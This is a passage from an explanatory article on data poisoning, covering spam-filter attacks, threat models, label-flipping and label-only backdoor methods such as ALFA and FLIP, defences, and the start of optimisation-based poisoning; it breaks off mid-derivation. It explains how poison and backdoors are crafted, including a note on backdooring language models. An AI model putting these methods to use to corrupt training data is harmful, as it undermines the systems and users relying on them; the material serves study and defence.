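# Data poisoning attacks on machine learning, with basic experiments for students

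## What data poisoning is and what an attacker needs

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Researchers have demonstrated it on spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. An attacker can often do it by putting some examples where the model's owner will collect them, without breaking into a computer or altering the trained model directly. Owners now collect much of their data from sources they don't control, such as user reports and public web pages.

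### How a model learns from examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and nobody writes its rules by hand. Its developers collect *examples*, each of which pairs an input (an e-mail, a picture of a handwritten digit) with a *label* (spam, 7). The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, its *parameters* or weights. A *loss* function scores each prediction against the label: close to zero when the model gives the right class with confidence, large when it gives a wrong one with confidence. Training is the search for the parameters that make the average loss over the training set as small as possible. For $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, and a loss $L$, the trainer looks for

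$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

An attacker who adds $m$ poisoned examples adds $m$ terms to this sum, and the search treats them exactly like the others. If those terms contradict clean examples, the two groups pull the parameters in opposite directions, and the clean majority limits the damage. If they involve a feature that clean data rarely contains, such as a white square in the corner of a digit image, the clean examples do almost nothing to counteract them.

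A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low average loss on the training set is weak evidence that it will work on new inputs. Developers therefore keep a *test set* out of training and measure accuracy on that. This accuracy covers only inputs that resemble the test set, and an attacker can exploit this by making the model fail on other inputs.

Training is one step in a longer *training pipeline*. One person collects the data, often a different person labels it, and a script removes duplicates and junk. The training run follows, and weeks or months later the owner repeats the process with fresh data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three situations that expose an owner. The owner may train a model from scratch on outside data, download a ready-made model and *fine-tune*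 it (train it further on a smaller data set for a particular task), or hand the whole training job to an outside firm. In the last case, a dishonest firm can do almost anything, and the owner can only test the model it returns.

### A definition and its hard cases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that supplies much of the field's vocabulary. In the current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying samples. Spelled out, this gives three conditions:

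- **An adversary.** Somebody wants the model to behave otherwise than its owner intends, and acts on that wish.
- **Changed training data.** That person adds or alters examples, or their labels, and the owner trains on them.
- **An effect through learning.** The model's behaviour changes because training on those examples moved its parameters.

| Case | Adversary | Changed training data | Effect through learning | Data poisoning? |
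|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labelling mistakes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Altered input to a finished model (evasion) | yes | no | no | no |
| Instructions hidden in a prompt or retrieved document | yes | no | no | no |
| Direct editing of the weights | yes | no | no | no |
| Tay, copying text on command | yes | no | no | no |
| Tay, learning from its users | yes | unproven | unproven | unproven |
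| Nightshade pictures that a developer trains on | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A tired annotator who labels a 4 as a 9 adds the same term to the training loss as an attacker who does it on purpose. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless exclude failures without an adversary from their subject. This distinction is useful in practice because accidental errors occur mostly on examples that people find confusing, while an attacker picks the examples that do the most harm. A training method that tolerates accidental errors in 5% of the examples may therefore still fail when an attacker chooses which 5% to corrupt.

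In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model until the model gets it wrong, but doesn't change the model's parameters. One message can serve as both evasion and poisoning. A spammer who pads an advertisement with innocent words to get it past the filter is attempting evasion. If the recipient reports the message as spam and the filter retrains on the report, the message becomes a poison sample, because the filter now treats the innocent words as evidence of spam.

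Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read while it works. It succeeds because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In the indirect version, the attacker plants the text in a web page or document that the system retrieves. Removing the document stops the behaviour, whereas the effect of a poison sample remains in the model's parameters after the sample is removed. Some researchers loosely use "knowledge poisoning" to describe planting documents in a retrieval store. A planted page becomes a poison sample in the strict sense if a developer later scrapes it into a training set.

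NIST calls direct interference with a model's parameters *model poisoning*. The term covers a supplier who delivers a tampered model, but it matters most in *federated learning*, where many participants train on their own machines and send only parameter updates to a central server. A participant who computes an update correctly from corrupted local examples is poisoning the data, while one who makes up the update is poisoning the model. Cinà and colleagues define data poisoning more broadly, so that it also includes an attacker's control over an outsourced training run. This difference matters when comparing results across papers, because an attacker who runs the training doesn't have to get poisoned examples past whoever collects the data.

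Nightshade, a tool from researchers at the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures before posting them. People hardly notice the changes, but an image generator that trains on enough such pictures learns a false association, such as between the word "dog" and the look of a cat. The pictures meet all three conditions for poisoning only once a developer trains on them. "Adversary" here means a person whose aim for the model conflicts with the trainer's, and implies no moral judgement. An artist whose work a company took without asking can be an adversary and still be in the right. Glaze, an earlier tool from the same group, is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style, and it also takes effect only through training.

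### Did Tay learn from its users?

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post a stream of offensive messages. Vassilev and colleagues call this the first example of a real-world poisoning attack and say that Tay updated in real time on its conversations. Cinà and colleagues also write that Tay learned offensive statements from users. The public evidence is weaker than these accounts suggest.

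Users had discovered that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me", and one of them posted instructions on the message board 4chan. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a personal blog that reconstructed the events, first claimed that Tay absorbed the dictated text and recombined it in later conversations. The blogger then searched for such reuse, found no evidence of it, and withdrew the claim. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, also a personal blog post, argues that copying on command explains Tay's behaviour far better than learning does.

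According to an account in the AI Incident Database, however, Tay did pick up some of the trolls' language and produce it unprompted. In the account's example, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Nobody seems to have dictated that sentence, but it could equally have come from text Microsoft trained Tay on before the release, so it is weak evidence that Tay learned from users. Better evidence would be a phrase that one group of users fed to Tay and that Tay later repeated to unconnected users. Microsoft was in a position to settle the question but did not. The Next Web (2016) reported that the company blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a "specific vulnerability", but did not explain what the vulnerability was.

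Tay is therefore poor evidence for claims about data poisoning, because a program can repeat text on request without learning anything.

### The spam-filter attacks

Spam filters give a clearer early record. By 2004 most popular spam products included a personal filter of the *naive Bayes* type, which learns from a user's own mail how strongly each word points to spam. For a word $t$, with $S$ for spam and $L$ for legitimate mail, the filter estimates

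$$P(S\mid t)=\frac{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)}{P(t\mid S)\,P(S)+P(t\mid L)\,P(L)}$$

and combines the values for all the words in a message into one score. The estimates come from counts, and spammers write part of the mail that goes into the counts.

Much of what people then called "Bayesian poisoning" was evasion. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks and distinguished attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to corrupt the filter's data until it blocks legitimate mail. When he tested the simplest trick, adding random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the messages got through. A more sophisticated version found words that worked against one particular user, but it required sending 10,000 messages and using hidden images to detect which ones the user had received. The attacker was not trying to change what the victim's filter had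 learned in either case. Graham-Cumming also noticed that opinion on whether poisoning worked followed commercial interest, with firms selling other kinds of filter saying it did and the makers of Bayesian filters saying it did not.

*A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers* (Stern, Mason and Shepherd, March 2004) describes an attack that meets all three conditions. The researchers took a public collection of 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam messages. To every spam message they added words drawn at random from a list of the 1,000 most common English words, two in the subject line and 100 in the body. This alone puts any given word from the list in nearly 10% of the spam. Suppose a word used to occur in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and that the two kinds of mail are equally frequent. The formula gives a spam probability of 0.01/0.11, or about 9%, before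 the attack, and roughly 0.106/0.206, or 51%, after it. The attack has made this word, and hundreds of others that used to count in a message's favour, neutral.

Spam precision, the share of messages classified as spam that really are spam, fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, which means that the filter rejected roughly 235 legitimate messages across the whole collection, up from about 87. In a variant of the filter that discarded uninformative words, precision fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. The spammers gained nothing directly, since the poisoned filter caught every one of their messages. Stern and colleagues doubted that the attack would work outside the laboratory, because all the big spammers would have to take part and each would have an incentive to leave the work to the others. A filter with a long history of clean mail would also shift only slowly.

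Graham-Cumming also tested a poisoning attack on a filter that retrained on every message it classified. He sent it spam whose body was a single made-up eight-letter word. Each of these messages increased the denominator in the filter's spam frequencies, which lowered the probability it assigned to each genuine spam word. The share of real spam the filter caught fell from 99.80% to just under 97%. To get 101 real spam messages delivered, he had to send 341,700 fake ones, about 97% of all the mail in the test. He judged poisoning "real, but either impractical or defeatable", which was fair given the evidence in 2006.

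*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that required far less of the attacker. The target was SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. In this *dictionary attack*, each message contains an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The victim's filter trains on these messages as spam and afterwards treats nearly every word in a legitimate message as suspicious. With 101 such messages added to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that, in the researchers' judgement, most users would gain nothing by keeping it. Mason, who co-wrote the 2004 report, called the attack very similar to the earlier one in *interesting paper*, a 2008 post to the SpamBayes mailing list, and said he had not seen spammers use it. Vassilev and colleagues list later attempts in the wild.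 Attackers sent millions of e-mails to shift Gmail's spam filter. Others uploaded near-copies of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, which caused the family to be misclassified.

NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms, but the 2004 report is older and fits NIST's definition. After 2008, research moved from e-mail to general learning algorithms, as in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). From 2017 it moved to image networks. This research produced three families of attack: label flipping, poison points computed by optimisation, and backdoors planted with a trigger.

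### The threat model

A result about poisoning holds only for the kind of attacker that researchers assumed. Security researchers call these assumptions the *threat model*. For poisoning, it specifies the attacker's goal, what they know, and which parts of the data and how much of it they can change.

Poisoning attacks differ in their goal. An *indiscriminate attack* aims to lower overall accuracy, as the dictionary attack does. A *targeted attack* aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs without altering those inputs. A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a certain pattern, called the *trigger*, and has no effect otherwise. The *target class* is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to inputs containing the trigger.

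NIST sorts these goals by the kind of security they violate. Indiscriminate poisoning is an *availability* attack because it leaves users without a working service. Targeted and backdoor poisoning are *integrity* attacks because the service still runs but gives the attacker's answers. Older papers use these terms differently. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, proposed an early taxonomy in 2006. The 2008 spam-filter paper classifies attacks by three independent criteria: whether the attacker influences the training data, whether the harm is missed spam (integrity) or blocked legitimate mail (availability), and whether the attack is targeted or indiscriminate. Under that scheme, a targeted attack can also be an availability attack, a combination that NIST's poisoning categories don't include.

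The *focused attack* from the same paper is of that sort. Suppose a company bidding for a contract wants to stop the customer from seeing a rival's offer. It sends the customer spam full of words that the offer is likely to contain, such as the rival's name and products, and the filter learns to treat them as signs of spam. Nelson and colleagues tried this on 20 randomly chosen legitimate messages, each time with 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

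**Knowledge.** In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, type of model and settings. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the model's answers. *Gray-box* attacks fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but defenders study this case because it shows them the worst they might face. An attacker who lacks the victim's model can often train a substitute on similar data and use it to compute poison that also works on the real model. Cinà and colleagues also consider whether the attacker knows in advance which test inputs the model should get wrong, which earlier papers tended to leave unstated. Some attacks work only on the specific inputs they were designed for.

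The spam-filter case shows how knowledge turns into savings. Let $\mathbf{p}$ stand for the attacker's beliefs about the next legitimate message, as a list with one probability for each word, and let $I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})$ be the spam score that message $\mathbf{m}$ gets after the filter has trained on attack message $\mathbf{a}$. The attacker wants the $\mathbf{a}$ that maximises the expected score,

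$$\max_{\mathbf{a}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{m}\sim\mathbf{p}}\big[I_{\mathbf{a}}(\mathbf{m})\big].$$

In SpamBayes, adding a word to the attack message does not change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. Adding more words therefore never hurts the attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the next message should include every possible word, which in practice means a dictionary. If the attacker knows the exact message, the words in it work just as well, and there may be only a few hundred of them instead of the dictionary's 98,568.

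**What the attacker can change.** Some attackers control only the labels, like a dishonest annotator. Others control only the inputs, like people who upload files to a malware-scanning service, where antivirus engines supply the labels. An attacker who controls both has the most freedom. NIST calls the lack of control over labels a *label limit*. An attack that respects this limit is a *clean-label attack*, in which every poison sample carries a label that a human checker would accept. The dictionary attack is a clean-label attack because its messages, though they look odd, are spam and are labeled as spam in the training set. Nelson and colleagues further restricted their attacker to changing the bodies of messages, not the headers.

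In a backdoor attack, the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later put it into the inputs that the trained model receives. NIST lists this second requirement separately as *testing data control* and notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training and testing data.

Papers report the amount of poison as a *poison count*, the number of poison samples, or as a *poison rate*, their share of the training set. The dictionary attack had a poison count of 101 and a poison rate of 1%. In a training set of a million messages, the same 101 would be a rate of 0.01%. Whether they would still do harm depends on what the honest data contains, and can be calculated with the formula for word scores.

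SpamBayes uses that formula with spam and legitimate mail weighted equally, before some smoothing. With 5,000 messages of each kind, a surname that appears in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the name raises its score to 0.95. If everything except the attack is a hundred times larger, so that the name appears in 500 of 500,000 legitimate messages, the same 101 attack messages raise the score only to 0.17, and the attacker would need about a hundred times as many to reach 0.95. The effect on such a word therefore depends on the attack's share of the training data. For a word that no honest message contains, however, the raw score is 1 in both cases, and the smoothing depends only on how many messages contain the word. A larger clean data set then gives no protection, because only the number of attack messages matters. Something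 similar may explain a 2025 result in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes.

Even the number of poisoned samples can be misleading when samples differ in size. When the dictionary attack reached 204 messages, or 2% of the training set, those messages contained about seven times as many words as all the unpoisoned messages combined. A defender who checked the length of messages, rather than only counting them, would find the attack at once.

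### Two measures of success

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on unaltered test data. An indiscriminate attack succeeds only to the extent that it lowers clean accuracy compared with a model trained without the poison, and an owner who monitors ordinary performance figures will usually notice the drop. A backdoor attacker wants clean accuracy to stay high, because the owner will use a model that does well on the test set.

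Backdoors therefore need a second figure. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs, not truly of the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. Write $T$ for the test set, $c$ for the target class and $\tau(x)$ for input $x$ with the trigger added. Then

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\big|\{(x,y)\in T:\; y\neq c,\; f_\theta(\tau(x))=c\}\big|}{\big|\{(x,y)\in T:\; y\neq c\}\big|}.$$

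Suppose a test set holds 1,000 digits, 100 of each kind, and the target class is 7. The attack success rate excludes the 100 real sevens, which leaves 900 images. If the model classifies 810 of them as 7 once they carry the trigger, the attack success rate is 90%.

Including the real sevens would inflate the attack success rate. Suppose a clean model recognises all 100 sevens, with or without the trigger, and mistakes nine of the other 900 triggered images for a 7. Its attack success rate is 9 out of 900, or 1%. Including the sevens would raise it to 109 out of 1,000, or about 11%, and make a harmless model look slightly backdoored. The clean model's 1% is also worth reporting because it shows how often the trigger produces the target class by accident.

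Neither figure suits a targeted attack, which either succeeds or fails on a chosen input. Researchers therefore repeat the attack on many inputs and report how often it worked. The focused attack on SpamBayes used 20 targets, which is a small number for this purpose because each target changes the success rate by five percentage points.

Measuring clean accuracy also requires clean test data, which experimenters do not always use. In the 2004 experiment, the test spam also contained the injected words, so the poisoned filter's success in catching all of it does not show how the filter would treat ordinary spam. The drop in precision is a more trustworthy result because the legitimate test messages were unaltered.

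## Label flipping

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the inputs. People who supply only the labels, such as anonymous workers paid to annotate images, can carry out this attack. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that can ask users to check its classifications and then learn from their answers.

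A flipped example is not clean-label, because anyone who compares the picture with its label can see the mistake. But the attack leaves no strange-looking artefacts in the inputs, as the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. The damage depends much more on which labels the attacker flips than on how many.

### Random flips

Suppose that honest labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and that somebody flips each of them with probability $e$, whatever the input. Write $y$ for the honest label and $\tilde y$ for the recorded one. For any input $x$,

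$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\mid x]=(1-e)\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]+e\,\mathbb{E}[-y\mid x]=(1-2e)\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x].$$

The best classifier outputs $+1$ where the expected label is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. Random flips shrink the expected label by the same factor for every input. As long as $e$ is below $1/2$, that factor is positive, so no sign changes and the best classifier stays the same. For example, if 90% of the original labels for some input are $+1$, the expected label is 0.8. With 20% flips it falls to 0.48, so 74% of the recorded labels are still $+1$. At $e = 1/2$ the labels contain no information.

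With $K$ classes, let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the honest label is $k$, and let each flip pick one of the $K-1$ wrong labels with equal probability. Then

$$P(\tilde y=k\mid x)=(1-e)\,p_k(x)+\frac{e}{K-1}\big(1-p_k(x)\big)=\frac{e}{K-1}+\Big(1-\frac{eK}{K-1}\Big)p_k(x).$$

The factor in front of $p_k(x)$ is positive when $e$ is below $(K-1)/K$, so the most common label stays the most common. With ten classes, this threshold is 90%. Even when 80% of labels are flipped, an unmistakable 7 keeps its correct label 20% of the time and gets each wrong label about 9% of the time.

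Real models lose accuracy well before these thresholds. The derivation assumes the trainer knows the exact share of each label at every input, which would take unlimited data. With finite data, flips weaken the signal without reducing the random variation around it. In the two-class case, a trainer needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many examples to tell a slightly positive expected label from a slightly negative one. That is about 2.8 times as many at 20% flips and 25 times at 40%.

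Label flipping harms flexible models because they base each prediction on few examples. If 20% of the training labels are flipped, a classifier that copies the label of the single closest training example will be wrong on about 20% of otherwise easy inputs. A vote among the five closest examples would be wrong about 6% of the time, and a vote among 25 almost never. A large neural network can memorise individual wrong labels, which has much the same effect as copying the label of the closest example.

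Linear models have less capacity to memorise, but their loss function can make them sensitive to flipped labels. A *support vector machine* (SVM) separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on both sides. It gives each input a score $f(x)$, positive on one side and negative on the other, and trains on the *hinge loss* $\max(0, 1-yf(x))$. A correctly labelled example with a score of 5 has zero loss. Flipping its label raises the loss to 6, although it is still only one error. A few flipped examples far from the boundary can therefore pull the boundary towards them. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a result by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss is not robust even to uniform random flips. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), Khan and Abusager flipped labels at random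 in a set of 8,000 images. Two linear models lost accuracy, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost very little.

### The same number of flips in one place

In a balanced training set of 8,000 digit images, with 800 of each digit, flipping 400 labels gives a poison rate of 5%. If the attacker flips labels at random, each digit keeps about 760 correct labels, or 95%. If the attacker instead changes 400 labels from 0 to 1, half of the zeros are labeled 0 and half are labeled 1, so one more flip would make 1 the most common label for a zero. Random flips would have to corrupt 7,200 labels to produce such a tie.

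The derivation still holds in the concentrated case, but $e$ must be the flip rate among the inputs in question, which is 50% for zeros. The owner may not notice the problem from the overall accuracy, because if the trained model mistakes half of all zeros for ones, accuracy on a balanced test set falls by only about five percentage points. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit would make the problem obvious.

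An attacker can concentrate the flips further. Suppose 40 of the zeros have a slash through them and the attacker relabels only those as 8. This changes just 0.5% of the labels in the training set but all the labels of slashed zeros, so a model can learn to classify slashed zeros as 8 while still classifying ordinary zeros correctly. Label flipping then works as a targeted attack. Experiments with random flips can miss this effect. *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), for instance, flipped the same percentage of labels in each of seven malware families, so no family had a higher flip rate than the others.

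### Flips chosen to do the most damage

An attacker can concentrate flips on one class without knowing anything about the model. An attacker who knows the model and the training data can search for the most damaging set of flips. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study of this threat in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) formulated it as an optimisation problem in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*.

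The search is hard because flips interact. Each one moves the boundary, which changes how much damage the next one does. Choosing the best 20 flips out of 300 labels means comparing more than $7\times10^{30}$ combinations. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried it by brute force and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximate method, ALFA, looks for a flipped training set $S'$ that fits the old model badly and the new model well. Let $f_S$ be the model trained on the clean set, $f_{S'}$ the model trained on the flipped set, and $V$ the loss. Leaving out a term that penalises complicated boundaries, ALFA minimises

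$$\sum_{(x,y')\in S'}\Big[V\big(y',f_{S'}(x)\big)-V\big(y',f_S(x)\big)\Big]$$

with a cap on the number of flips. The subtracted term favours flips that the clean model counts as serious errors. The other term favours flips that agree with one another, so that a single new boundary can fit them. Random flips mostly contradict their neighbours, and no smooth boundary fits them all.

The researchers compared ALFA with three simpler strategies. One flips labels at random. *Nearest-first* flips the labels of the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless annotator would by confusing ambiguous cases. *Furthest-first* flips the labels of the clearest cases, as a malicious annotator might. On artificial data with 100 training points, 20 random flips hardly changed the test error of an SVM with a curved boundary, but 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from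 5.1% to 40.8% on another.

They then ran the comparison on ten public data sets and recorded what percentage of the labels each strategy had to flip before the test error reached 50%, the same as random guessing between two equally common classes. The table shows the results for three of the data sets, with 200 training examples each.

| Data set | Boundary | Random | Nearest-first | Furthest-first | ALFA |
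|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | straight | 43.7 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 29.8 |
| a9a | curved | 31.5 | 74.9 | 18.8 | 12.0 |
| satimage | straight | 45.4 | 70.3 | 29.8 | 25.5 |
| satimage | curved | 41.8 | 68.8 | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| seismic | straight | 40.7 | 71.3 | 28.3 | 28.7 |
| seismic | curved | 24.0 | 64.4 | 13.5 | 7.4 |

The random column fits the derivation fairly well. Across all ten data sets, models with a straight boundary failed once 37% to 47% of the labels were flipped at random, slightly below the 50% that holds for unlimited data. Models with a curved boundary, which can follow individual labels more closely, failed at anything from 7% to 42%. Nearest-first is by far the weakest strategy, which is reassuring because most honest labeling mistakes are of this kind.

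Xiao, Xiao and Eckert write that ALFA needs fewer flips than the other strategies for both straight and curved boundaries. At this training size, their figures support this for curved boundaries on all ten data sets, but for straight boundaries, furthest-first did as well or better on five of the ten. An attacker facing a linear model therefore gains little from the optimisation and can mislabel the most obvious examples instead.

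The training sets in these experiments were small, with at most 300 examples. For curved boundaries, the attacker also had to flip a larger share of the labels as the training set grew. On the seismic data, ALFA needed to flip 4.3% of 100 labels but 9.6% of 300. The most alarming percentages may therefore not carry over to training sets of realistic size. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later added stronger search methods, again assuming an attacker with perfect knowledge. With 200 training points, their best attack flipped 10% of the labels and raised the error of a curved-boundary SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%. They warn that switching to a more flexible boundary can increase the damage, because carefully placed flips bend it more easily.

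Yerlikaya and Bahtiyar (2022), in *Data poisoning attacks against machine learning algorithms*, compared six algorithms, including SVMs, logistic regression, random forests and nearest-neighbour voting. They attacked each with random label flips and with flips chosen by distance, on data sets for detecting spam, botnets, malware and cancer. An algorithm's robustness depended heavily on the data set, although some algorithms did better than the rest on almost all the data sets. A ranking of "robust" algorithms based on one data set may therefore not hold for others. Most early attacks dealt with only two classes and fairly simple models. *BadLabel* (2023) aimed to address this gap with flips designed for deep networks and many classes.

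### A backdoor made only of labels

A conventional backdoor attack adds a trigger to some training images and labels them as the target class. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only the labels, so no training image contains the trigger. An owner who collects the images personally but buys the labels is therefore still vulnerable to backdoors.

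The attacker first trains a private model on conventionally backdoored data and saves its parameters along the way. The next step is to find labels for the *clean* images that push a model along the same path. Let $\theta_k$ be a saved set of parameters, $\theta_{k+1}$ the parameters after one training step on the backdoored data, and $\phi_{k+1}$ the parameters after one step from the same $\theta_k$ on clean images with the candidate labels. FLIP adjusts the labels to reduce

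$$\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}.$$

This gives every image a graded preference over the classes. FLIP then flips only the images with the strongest preference for a wrong class.

Jha and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the trigger was a wave pattern over the whole image, flipping 1,000 labels (2% of the training set) made the model assign 99.4% of the triggered test images to the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With small black-and-white patches in the four corners, 300 flips gave a success rate of 95.3%. But when the trigger was a change to three pixels, 1,000 flips achieved only 21.2%. The three-pixel trigger probably did worse because ordinary photographs contain faint traces of waves and of contrast in the corners, which the flipped labels can tie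 to the target class, but almost nothing that resembles the three altered pixels.

The results also depended on the type of network. The same 1,000 flips with the wave trigger reached 81.2% on one alternative network and 48.0% on another, even though the attacker knew which network the victim would use. In further tests, the researchers relaxed that assumption and still planted backdoors.

They also looked at *distillation*, in which a developer trains a new model (the student) on the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). Developers had regarded this as a defence, and it worked against an ordinary backdoor. The attack succeeded 99.8% of the time on the teacher but only 0.2% of the time on a student trained on clean images. However, a version of FLIP that corrupts the teacher's graded outputs still planted a backdoor in the student.

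An attack can be both label flipping and a backdoor, because "label flipping" describes what the attacker changes and "backdoor" describes what the model learns. An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels, but being able to change the images as well makes this much easier, especially with a small trigger.

### Training against flipped labels

Defences built for random label noise do little against flips chosen by an attacker. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tested ALFA on an SVM that used a correction from Biggio and colleagues, which assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong. The corrected SVM withstood random flips but still performed badly under ALFA.

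Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, propose FLORAL, a method that trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker identifies the examples with the most influence on the SVM's boundary and flips the labels of a random selection of them. The SVM then takes one training step on the result. If the data already contain poisoned labels, the flips can also correct some of them, because mislabelled examples tend to be influential and, with two classes, flipping a wrong label makes it right. Bal and colleagues found that FLORAL corrected 25–35% of the poisoned labels in this way.

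The experiment tested FLORAL on IMDB film reviews, which the model has to sort into positive and negative. The comparison models were RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, and a plain SVM that, like FLORAL, uses RoBERTa's internal representations of the reviews. The table shows accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews at the end of training.

| Flipped labels | RoBERTa | Plain SVM | FLORAL |
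|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by about nine points, but the plain SVM achieved all but about half a point of that gain without adversarial training. The adversarial training made a much larger difference on an artificial two-dimensional data set, where FLORAL reached 86.5% with 20% of labels flipped and the plain SVM reached 77.1%. A neural network trained to resist altered inputs came close to FLORAL on that data set, with 85.3%.

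Researchers also disagree about which labels the simulated attacker should flip. Bal and colleagues argue that flips far from the boundary are easy to spot and that the dangerous ones change the labels of the *support vectors*, the examples on or inside the margin that fix the boundary's position. In the experiments of Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, however, flipping the examples nearest the boundary did the least damage, and flipping the furthest did a great deal of damage. Bal and colleagues also poisoned their own two-dimensional data by flipping points further from the boundary. They report that FLORAL held up better than its rivals against ALFA and against the attack that Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) describe in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, so training against one kind of flip seems to help against others. None of those attackers designed their flips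 with FLORAL in mind, but an attacker who knew about the defence could.

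## Poison points computed by optimisation

An attacker who can submit new inputs or alter existing ones, rather than only flip labels, can calculate which inputs would do the most harm. This calculation was easy for the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, because adding a word to the attack message never weakened the attack. For most models, the attacker has to work out how each possible poison sample would affect training.

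### Moving an average

A *nearest-centroid classifier* stores the average of each class, called its *centroid*, and assigns a new input to the class with the closer centroid. Suppose each input is a single number, and the training set has 100 examples of class A that average −1 and 100 of class B that average +1. The boundary is halfway between the centroids, at 0. An attacker adds ten points at +10 with the label A. The sum of the A values rises from −100 to 0, so the A centroid moves to 0 and the boundary to 0.5.

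Ten points at +1, where a typical B example lies, would have moved the boundary only to 0.09. In general, ten points at position $v$ put the boundary at

$$b(v)=\frac12\left(\frac{10v-100}{110}+1\right)=\frac{v+1}{22}.$$

The boundary moves in proportion to $v$, so the attacker should place the points as far out as possible. If both classes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the ten points at +10 raise the error rate from 15.9% to 18.8%. At +21 the two centroids coincide. Just beyond that, they change places, so the classifier swaps the two classes and the error rate jumps to about 74%.

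Capping the values removes most of this power. If the owner accepts nothing above 3, ten points move the boundary only to about 0.18 and raise the error rate to 16.3%. The attacker would need about 33 points to reach 0.5. Outlier filters rely on the same idea.

### The two-level problem

The centroid example is easy because one line of algebra gives the result of training. Most models have no such formula, so the attacker has to include the training itself in the problem. Cinà and colleagues write the general version as one optimisation inside another. In slightly simplified notation,

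$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{A}}\; L\big(D_{\text{val}},\hat\theta(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\theta(P)\in\arg\min_\theta\; L\big(D\cup P,\,\theta\big).$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ is the set of poison samples, and $L$ is the loss. The condition on the right is the owner's ordinary training run, which finds the parameters $\hat\theta(P)$ that fit the clean and poisoned examples together. The attacker's objective, on the left, is to choose $P$ to maximise the resulting model's loss on $D_{\text{val}}$, a *validation set* of clean examples that stand in for the inputs the model will receive later. The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains every poison set the attacker can submit. Its definition includes limits such as a cap on the values and a requirement that the labels look correct.

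The two levels have opposing objectives. The owner minimises the loss on the training data, while the attacker wants to maximise it on the validation data, which comes from the same source as the clean training data.

An attacker can improve a poison sample $x_p$ in small steps, given the gradient, which shows how the validation loss changes as $x_p$ moves. The poison sample does not appear in the validation loss, though, and affects it only through the trained parameters. By the chain rule,

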